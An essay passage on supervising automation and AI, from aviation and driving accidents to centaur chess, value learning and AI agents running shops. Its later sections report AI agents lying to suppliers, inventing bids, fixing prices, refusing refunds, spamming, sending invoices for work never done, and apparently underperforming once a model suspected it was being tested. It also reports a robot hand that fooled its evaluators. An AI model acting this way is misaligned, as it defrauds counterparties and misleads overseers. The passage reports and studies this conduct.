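
Kaber and Endsley found that students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer carried it out. When the computer also helped think up strategies, they dealt with fewer, possibly because comparing its suggestions with their own took time. Bainbridge mentions a similar result from 1980, in which computer help made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

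Experiments of this kind disagree a good deal, so a 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it always fell.

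| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect because the tallest trees fall hardest. (DOA stands for degree of automation.) The correlations are based on ranks, so they measure how consistent the pattern is but not how much worse people perform.

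The pattern was strongest in the six experiments that compared machines that only analysed information with machines that also selected an action. In these experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This makes sense if people stay aware of a situation mainly by deciding what to do about it. But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 figure is much less certain than it looks.

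*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) reports the same trade-off in a later experiment at Idaho National Laboratory, in which participants ran a simulated chemical plant. With full automation, the plant ran better in normal conditions, but participants were less aware of its state and did worse when a fault occurred. Manual control gave poorer but more consistent results.

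### Whether the pattern holds for trained crews

Most participants in these experiments were students who had just learned an artificial task. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, instead studied licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. A computer system helped the crews carry out procedures, with varying degrees of automation. The crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, and their performance after a failure did not fall.

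Wickens and colleagues objected that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, while the computer helping the crew kept working. The awareness questionnaire asked which measurements were important, so a crew could score well without knowing their values at the time. Each condition had only eight crews, which may be too few to detect a difference. The crews also reported feeling more out of the loop as the degree of automation rose. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and stood by their conclusion.

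The objection about the valve is a fair criticism of the test, but it also exposes a weakness in the older experiments, where the automation usually stops or gives wrong advice for no reason the participant could discover. Real automation often fails because of bad input, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX, and an experienced operator may recognise the conditions in which that happens. But most experiments include several failures in one session, and people watch more closely after the first, whereas a pilot may go years without seeing the automation fail. Laboratory figures could therefore be higher or lower than the true effect among professionals.

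### Air France Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 was an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 31 May 2009. It was at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The speed readings became unreliable, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection.

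At that moment the aircraft was flying normally, and the pilots could have kept it level by holding a suitable pitch and engine power until the readings came back. Instead, according to the 2012 report by the French accident investigator BEA, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up while struggling to stop the aircraft rolling from side to side. It climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. The stall warning came on less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot at the controls kept pulling back, and the aircraft stalled.

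The probes had cleared within about a minute. But the aircraft was soon falling with its nose up, and its measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings. This silenced the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but when the pilot briefly did so, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not identify the stall in time either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

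Much of this resembles what Bainbridge described. The pilot's corrections were too strong for the thin air at that altitude, where he had little experience of flying by hand. BEA found that neither co-pilot had received training in high-altitude manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They also had to work out what was wrong while their instruments disagreed.

Other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely, so the accident doesn't prove that crews generally can't cope with such a failure. Training, the behaviour of the stall warning and poor communication between the pilots all contributed. The automation also contributed, by leaving the crew short of practice and by handing them control at the most difficult moment.

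### Drivers who watch the car drive

The supervisor of a car usually has less time to intervene than an airline crew. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph, with a safety operator at the wheel, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

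Uber's software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response, to limit unnecessary braking, and had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. This left the operator as the main safeguard. She was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact and began to steer too late.

At 44 mph the car covered about 110 metres in those 5.6 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 55 metres to stop, though a driver would not have seen Herzberg as early as the car's sensors did. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for failing to guard against complacency. Until the previous autumn, Uber had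 used two people in each test car. After that, one operator spent hours alone in a car that rarely made a serious mistake, a situation that vigilance research had warned about for decades.

Millions of ordinary drivers now supervise partial automation, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. If the system makes fewer mistakes than drivers do and drivers watch it properly, crashes should fall. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found little evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW models prevents crashes beyond those the cars' collision-avoidance features already prevent. However, insurance records usually show whether a car has a system but not whether the driver was using it, so a modest benefit or harm could easily go unnoticed.

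Automatic emergency braking, which roughly halves front-to-rear crashes, leaves the driver in charge and acts when the driver makes a mistake. Partial automation, by contrast, does the driving and relies on the driver to notice its mistakes, a task people are worse at than driving.

Studies of drivers' attention are less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, while others did not. Drivers differ in how much they trust the automation, and they stay more alert on a motorway at rush hour than on an empty one.

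### When the machine improves

Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, describes a conundrum in which operators become less aware of what is happening and less able to take over as a system becomes more reliable. The calculation below uses invented catch rates to show how much of the improvement in reliability this can cancel. If a machine makes errors at a rate e and its supervisor catches a share c of them, errors get through at a rate of e × (1 − c).

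| Machine's error rate | Share the supervisor catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 1 in 10,000 |

If a machine makes a tenth as many errors but its supervisor's catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, half as many errors get through as before. If the machine makes half as many errors and the catch rate falls just as far, more errors get through than before. A tenfold improvement can't make the result worse, because even if the supervisor catches nothing, the same number of errors get through as before. The most worrying case is therefore a modest improvement that makes people stop paying attention.

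When errors are rare, that alone makes it hard for a supervisor to stay attentive. Suppose a supervisor reviews 200 decisions a day. If the machine gets 1 decision in 1,000 wrong, an error comes up about once every 5 working days. With a better machine that gets 1 in 10,000 wrong, an error comes up about once every 50 working days. A supervisor who catches half of those errors catches about two a year, and few people would keep checking carefully when they catch errors so rarely.

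Supervisors also make mistakes of their own, which the table ignores. If they wrongly overrule a share f of the machine's correct decisions, the total error rate is:

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Supervision helps only if it removes more errors than it adds, so f must be less than e × c / (1 − e). For the original machine, the supervisor can wrongly overrule at most about 1 in 1,100 correct decisions. For the better one, the limit is about 1 in 20,000, which is very demanding for human judgement. Once a machine is reliable enough, a person who often intervenes will make the results worse.

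The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but they may not be. If the improved machine has stopped making small errors but still makes the dangerous ones, the gain in safety is smaller than the table indicates. A supervisor might also overlook many minor errors but catch an obviously disastrous one, which would make supervision more valuable than its average catch rate implies.

### Supervising AI systems

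Some studies have measured how often people catch an AI system's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) tested radiologists for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists of all levels of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

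The researchers gave a wrong suggestion in 12 of the 40 main cases, so the rarity of errors does not explain these results. The radiologists looked at every image themselves and still moved towards the wrong answer. Some categories are hard to tell apart, and no comparison group worked without the advice, so it is unclear how many mistakes the advice caused. Still, a person checking each decision gives much less protection than they would if their judgement were independent of the machine's.

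*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the system alone. Combining the two tended to improve results when the person was better alone and worsen them when the system was. This fits the calculation above, because people found it hard to tell which of the system's answers to overrule. The average covers many designs, and in most experiments people had little time to learn the system's weaknesses.

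Early evidence suggests that doctors also lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the fall. If the fall does reflect a loss of skill, it took only months to appear, much sooner than the generational change Bainbridge worried about.

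### Remedies

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if that isn't practical. The evidence suggests that they should practise mental tasks as well as manual control. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and move the controls fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended training in general problem-solving strategies as well as in responses to particular faults.

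Driver monitoring addresses inattention more directly, using a sensor in the steering wheel or a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. It changes behaviour, but not always as intended. IIHS researchers followed 14 people who drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. The drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, and over time they got better at keeping the warnings from escalating. Some had learned to do this while continuing to do something else. A camera is harder to fool this way, but it detects only where drivers are looking, and they can look at the road while thinking about something else. In 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and found only one acceptable.

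A test that resembles the real task measures attention better than checking whether a driver nudges the steering wheel. Airport security software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener it was a test. Screeners therefore see targets more often and get regular feedback. Bainbridge had warned against making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. The airport method avoids this problem because it doesn't change the machine's performance. Safely inserting an imaginary pedestrian into a driver's view of the road would be much harder.

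Alerts suit events that are rare, urgent and easy for a sensor to detect. They are less useful when the operator has to work out a cause, and many alarms at once can confuse people, as they did the Lion Air crew. On Flight 447, neither pilot acted on a correct alarm. Bainbridge adds that automatic controllers should report when keeping a process steady takes unusual effort, so that they don't hide a growing fault. A set of NASA slides makes a broader case for transparency, meaning displays that help people understand what the automation is doing. Its author expects this to reduce the harm from failures without giving up the benefits of automation. That is plausible, but a display only helps people who are looking at it, and studying it takes some of the time the automation was supposed to save.

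Another approach is to leave the final action to people. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a flight experiment in which the computer found and identified targets. Pilots who released the weapon themselves responded faster on a separate monitoring task than pilots whose computer also released it. This supports the idea that making a choice keeps people alert. But pressing a button to approve a recommendation can become a habit, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the final decision themselves.

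In the Idaho experiment, Le Blanc and colleagues compared a flexible design, in which operators decided which tasks to automate, with a fixed intermediate design, in which the computer suggested actions and the operator chose. The flexible design did better in normal operation, but it improved neither operators' awareness nor their handling of faults. Operators can delegate most of the work when all is well, which leaves them as badly placed to handle a fault as anyone else monitoring an automated system.

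A more promising approach is to direct people's attention to the cases where it is most likely to matter. In the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, which involved more than 100,000 women, AI software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read each mammogram, or two if its score was among the highest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with the software found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work. The radiologists still read images all day, so they stayed in practice. This approach depends on software that can recognise difficult cases, which the Uber car could not do.

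Some failures leave too little time for any of these remedies. When a failure develops within seconds, Bainbridge advises making the response automatic, whatever it costs. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the process. SAE Level 4 similarly requires driverless cars to reach a safe stop without help. Level 2 cars, however, can legally rely on a driver who may have only a second or two to react and may not have needed to do so for months.

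## Strategic judgement: choosing goals and weighing them

When a radiologist and an AI system disagree about a mammogram, a biopsy can show which was right, because the goal of finding cancers is the same for both. A mistake is harder to define when the goal itself is in question.

People use the word "strategy" both for planning far ahead towards a fixed objective, such as winning a game or making as much money as possible in a year, and for choosing or changing the objective. Only the second is strategic control. Long-range planning is tactical, however many years ahead it extends, and machines are much better at it.

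### Human and computer chess teams

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. He later wrote that this let him concentrate on strategy, because the computer handled tactics. Chess players use "tactics" for short forcing sequences, such as a sacrifice that wins a piece four moves later, and "strategy" for slower plans, such as weakening the opponent's pawns. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. He concluded that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

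Between 2005 and 2008, a series of "freestyle" chess tournaments admitted any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first tournament, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Their skill lay mainly in deciding which positions the computers should examine more deeply and which program to believe when two disagreed. In those years, teams of people and computers outperformed both the best players and the best programs.

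In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used the program Rybka 3 to judge the moves in freestyle games and in games between programs alone. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the time limits overlapped but were not identical, and teams could use more computers than a program playing alone. Some of the teams' advantage may therefore have come from hardware.

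It is unclear exactly when people stopped improving the play of chess programs. According to the writer Kevin Kelly, human-computer teams won 53 games at a 2014 freestyle tournament and programs alone won 42, but those totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many of each took part. In a 2013 book, the economist Tyler Cowen had presented such teams as a model for future work. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), he wrote that programs had for years been so strong that a person added nothing by choosing between them. Another program was already making that choice by the time it became interesting again, when programs with very different designs appeared.

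In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use computers. Nearly all games in recent world championship finals have been draws, which also suggests that a person who simply plays the computer's move does about as well as anyone. But if chess is a draw when neither side makes a mistake, a small human contribution would not show in the results. The best test would be a long match between a program and the same program with a human partner, on equal hardware.

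There is also a good theoretical reason to expect the human contribution to vanish. As with any reliable machine, a partner helps only by overruling its mistakes more often than its good moves. The best programs have ratings some 700 points above the best players'. The standard rating formula converts a gap of d points into an expected score for the weaker side:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

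A person rated 700 points below a program would be expected to score about 0.017 points per game, or fewer than 2 points from 100 games. The rating gap is approximate because people and programs rarely play each other now, but a partner this much weaker will seldom know when to overrule the program.

### What a fixed winning condition provides

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned the long-range judgement that people were expected to supply. It started with only the rules and played 44 million games of chess against itself. For each position, its neural network produced a probability for every legal move and a forecast v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program used both to search ahead and choose a move. When the game ended with result z, training adjusted the network to reduce the squared error (z − v)² for the positions in that game.

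If a quiet pawn move early in the game tends to lead to a win fifty moves later, the forecast for the resulting position rises and the program plays the move more often, without anyone having to define a good pawn structure. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It often gave up pieces for lasting positional advantages, which chess players would call strategy.

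This method needs an unambiguous result that is free to obtain millions of times, which the rules of chess provide. A company deciding whether to close a factory can't test the decision repeatedly, and its owners and workers may disagree about which outcome counts as a success.

Even in chess, people set part of the objective. Some programs have a "contempt" setting, which determines how much they will risk to avoid a draw. A player who needs only a draw to win a tournament would set it lower than one who must win the game, and a parent playing a six-year-old may not want to win at all.

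### Weighing savings against jobs

Suppose a company has two plans. Plan A saves 10 million and costs 40 jobs, while plan B saves 6 million and costs none. Let v be the amount of money that the company would give up to keep one job. Plan A is better if:

10,000,000 − 40v > 6,000,000

This holds when v is below 100,000. More careful accounting might put plan A's savings at 10.4 million, which would raise the threshold to 110,000. But v can't be calculated from the savings, however accurate the figures are.

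Other facts do affect v. Suppose a forecast shows that each dismissed worker would lose 70,000 in earnings. A manager who counts only those losses, at face value, sets v at 70,000 and chooses plan A. A manager who thinks a loss to a worker matters twice as much as an equal gain to shareholders sets v at 140,000 and chooses plan B. Both accept the forecast, so a better one won't resolve their disagreement.

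A better plan might. Suppose software finds a plan C that saves 9 million and costs 10 jobs:

| Value placed on one job | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Below about 33,000 | A |
| About 33,000 to 300,000 | C |
| Above 300,000 | B |

Both managers now choose plan C. So planning, which machines do well, can sometimes make a disagreement about values irrelevant. If one manager valued a job at 400,000, the two would still disagree, and somebody would have to decide.

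### Learning values from choices

One reply is that a machine can learn v from people's choices instead of calculating it. If the company once rejected a cut that saved 50,000 per job and later accepted one that saved 150,000 per job, its v probably lies between the two. That range is too wide to decide between plans A and B, but further choices could narrow it.

People don't always choose consistently, so the usual method treats each choice as a matter of probability:

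P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)))

Here u_A and u_B are scores for the two options. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Software adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. It can then score options that nobody has compared.

Teaching machines goals through human comparisons works surprisingly well. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons of short video clips, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Writing a formula for a good backflip would have been much harder. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a language model trained partly on such comparisons to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. So machines can learn some human values, including standards that people cannot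 put into words.

They learn what the people making the comparisons approved of, which may differ from what those people wanted. In another experiment from the 2017 project, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object. The hand looked as if it was grasping the object, so the evaluators approved.

A record of choices can also fit several sets of values. Suppose the company accepts a cut that saves 80,000 per job one year and rejects one that saves 120,000 the next. It may have changed its mind, the second factory may have been in a town with no other employer, or one of the decisions may have been a mistake. Each explanation gives a different v. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that any pattern of behaviour fits many combinations of goals and errors, and that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. A developer can ask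 people for their reasons or add assumptions about which errors they make, but the inferred v then depends on those assumptions.

The developer also has to decide whose choices the machine will learn from. The managers' past decisions reveal their own values, and the 40 workers might set v much higher. If the machine learns from both groups, the developer has to decide how much weight to give each, which is another form of the original problem.

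Values also change. When a company delegates its layoff decisions to a machine, it stops making the choices from which the machine could learn that the company's view has changed. The machine might still predict the change, and perhaps predict it well, from what people say. But it is up to the company to decide whether it should be bound by that prediction.

Current models still have trouble with much simpler cases. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, though he reports that most feedback from other users was also negative.

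### Project Vend

In spring 2025 Anthropic let its AI model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. People from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the fridge and played the part of the wholesalers. Claudius was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

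The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. These were tactical errors because they were bad ways to pursue the profit Claudius had been told to make.

The discounts are harder to classify. Claudius offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. After an employee questioned this, it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. If Claudius misjudged the effect on profit, the error was tactical. But Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which covers the second phase, suggests that training to be helpful had led the models to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. On that explanation,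 the error was strategic, because Claudius ran a shop by a standard suited to an assistant and gave customers' wishes more weight than profit.

In the second phase, Anthropic used the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a rule requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. This made prices higher and waiting times longer, but both were more realistic.

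Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent as chief executive, to set targets and stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused and tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, so it was a poor check. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the chief executive.

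Some of the remaining errors came from the agents not knowing relevant facts. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which a 1958 US law forbids. They backed out once an employee told them about the law. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

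A more serious error concerned who was in charge. During a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department supported one option. Claudius accepted the claim and ended up announcing that a man called Mihir had been elected as the real chief executive. The people running the project had to reverse this. The error came from credulity, but it could have affected strategy because a chief executive sets the shop's goals.

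Customers outside Anthropic did more damage to a similar AI-run shop in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom. Futurism reports that the shop started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was ruined. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that journalists had talked the AI into giving away its whole stock. It also describes a larger AI-run shop in San Francisco that was losing money in September 2026.

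### Vending-Bench

Newer models do much better in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Suppliers may try to cheat it or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The instructions state that only the model's final bank balance counts.

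This is long-range planning towards a fixed objective, and scores have risen steadily. The best model in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average of $15,515. A good strategy could make roughly $63,000, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also describes how several models behaved, both alone and in a competitive version where they run machines at the same location:

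| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price-fixing in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing |

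Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the figure up. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old supplier's prices. In another, it quoted a discount that its current supplier had refused to give, and the new supplier matched it.

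Claudius had been too generous to customers, while most of these models treated customers or suppliers badly to make more money. Both are errors in weighing one goal against another. A real owner would want the business to make a profit, but also to obey the law and keep its word. The instructions did not mention the last two goals, and the models handled the omission differently. GPT-6 Astra's result shows that lying was not necessary for a high score.

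Later models have not steadily improved in this respect. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 had mostly abandoned the deceptive negotiation of earlier versions, but Claude Fable 5 resumed it and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids while reaching what was then a record balance. Its successor made less money and stopped fixing prices, but it still lied.

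A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation. Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout its simulated year that it was taking a test and recalled the paper describing the test, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. It placed small orders, bargained weakly and came 12th. So lies to simulated suppliers do not prove that a model would lie to real ones, and low scores may understate what a model can do.

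### Real businesses

Two tests in late 2026 used real money. In the first, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had earned any revenue. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Qwen kept the same objective throughout but did not weigh honesty against it.

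The second test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had stricter rules. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that it banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each devised and ran five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. All 15 lost money. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, and most of its revenue came from building-permit reports and funeral programmes. But it spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business, while Neon lost $256.

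Astra came first without selling anything, because it lost only $89 per business. It spent little and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away customers it could have served. Spending almost nothing was a sensible way to have the most money after 77 hours, but Fable's advertising may have been the better start if the objective was to build a business, since few new companies make a profit in their first three days. The people who designed the test determined which plan would win when they chose the deadline.

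The test also shows models setting limits for themselves. Fable refused to enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form, while Neon twice made one up. With five businesses per model, the profit figures are too uncertain to rank the models, but they show that planning a real business is still hard for machines that excel at games. The models' results so far therefore reflect tactical weakness as well as poor weighing of goals.

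### Hurricane forecasts and evacuation orders

Prediction and decision are more clearly separate in a hurricane than in a shop, because different people are responsible for each. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts the storm, and state and local officials decide whether to order people to leave.

Machines have become very good at forecasting. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported that Google DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths that season more accurately than the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. Its predictions of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones.

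An evacuation can itself cause harm. When Hurricane Rita approached Texas in 2005, millions of people left by road and about 100 died in the evacuation, including 23 nursing-home residents whose bus caught fire. Before Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the governor of Texas and the mayor of Houston had access to the same forecasts. The governor encouraged people in Houston to leave, but the mayor told them to stay, partly because of what had happened during Rita.

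Suppose one official would order an evacuation if the chance of a deadly flood were above 10%, and another only if it were above 30%. They disagree when the forecast chance is 20%, but agree when it is 2% or 90%. Better forecasts fall between 10% and 30% less often, so the officials' values affect the decision less often. But evacuating a large coastal city can take two days or more, and a storm's predicted position that far ahead is still typically off by tens of miles.

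Software could issue the evacuation order automatically whenever the forecast passed a threshold. Officials would then make their strategic decision in advance by choosing the threshold, much as the engineers of ACAS X decided how many needless climbs to accept. The officials would have to state openly how much risk to residents they would tolerate to avoid a needless evacuation, which may be one reason they prefer to decide case by case.

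### Google Clips

Google Clips, a small camera that went on sale in 2018 for $249, automated the choice of which moments to record, a choice people usually make for pleasure. The owner put it on a shelf or clipped it to something, and its software recorded silent clips of a few seconds when it detected a moment worth keeping. It had a shutter button but no screen. Google stopped selling it in October 2019.

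Google's engineers trained the camera's software on more than 50 million comparisons, in which human raters chose the better of two clips, to predict which clip a rater would prefer. The software also learned to recognise the faces it saw most often, so that it favoured the owner's family over strangers. But the raters didn't know the family, so they could recognise a sharp picture of a smiling child but couldn't know that it showed the last birthday a grandfather was there for.

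Clips may have failed because it chose badly or because people didn't want a camera to choose for them. Its withdrawal doesn't show which, because many people were also uneasy about a camera that watched a room by itself, and most buyers already had a good phone camera. Separating the first two explanations would require owners to compare its clips with pictures a person took at the same event, without knowing which were which. If they liked both equally but still preferred to take their own, the automation would have worked, but owners wouldn't have wanted it.

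Google's next step is some evidence that the software was good enough for a narrower task. Its Pixel 3 phone, released in late 2018, included Top Shot, a feature that captures frames from just before and after the user presses the shutter and recommends the best. The software finds a frame in which nobody is blinking, but the user still decides whether the occasion is worth a picture.

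## Automation at each level in software and AI research

Software work divides roughly into the same three levels. At the mechanical level, a compiler turns a programmer's instructions into machine code. At the tactical level, a coding agent, an AI model that can read files, edit them and run commands, chooses how to implement a request. At the strategic level, people decide what to build.

The compiler fits the mechanical level only loosely. If a programmer writes that a total equals price times quantity, the compiler produces instructions that load two numbers, multiply them and store the result. Unlike an autopilot, it doesn't hold a physical quantity at a set value, and it has no feedback loop, because it translates the program without measuring what happens when the program runs. It also makes some choices between means, such as which order of instructions will run fastest. It resembles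 an autopilot in that a fixed standard, the rules of the programming language, determines whether the result is correct. People have also handed the work over almost completely, and few programmers ever read the machine code.

The line between the tactical and strategic levels is less clear in software than in a driverless car, where the passenger names a destination. Suppose a company asks an agent to let customers export their orders. Choosing the file format is tactical. Whether to include cancelled orders depends on what customers want the file for, which the company may not have considered. Programmers often discover such gaps in the goal halfway through writing the code. The agent's goal can also be someone else's means, since the company wants the export feature only to keep customers. Below, a decision counts as strategic if it sets or changes the goal given to the agent.

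### How a coding agent works

In a coding agent, the model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the output goes back to the model, which writes the next command. Suppose an online shop charges for delivery twice when a customer changes address. The agent finds and reads the code that calculates delivery charges, then plans a fix. It writes a test that places an order, changes the address and checks that there is one charge. The test fails, which confirms that it reproduces the fault. The agent edits the code and runs the new test along with the project's existing ones. The new test passes, but an old test of refunds now fails because the refund code relied on the second charge. The agent keeps revising its edit and rerunning the tests until they all pass.

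This resembles a feedback loop in which the number of failing tests is the error. Cruise control uses a simple formula to convert the error into a correction, but a failed test shows only that something is wrong, so the agent has to work out what to change.

Tests make this work easier to automate because they are quick and cheap to run, so an agent can try many fixes in an hour. The agent can undo bad fixes using version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. Developers can also train models on large numbers of programming tasks and reward the attempts that pass, much as AlphaZero learned from the results of its games. Clear tests of success also help people who use the models. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes advice to give the model success criteria for checking its results.

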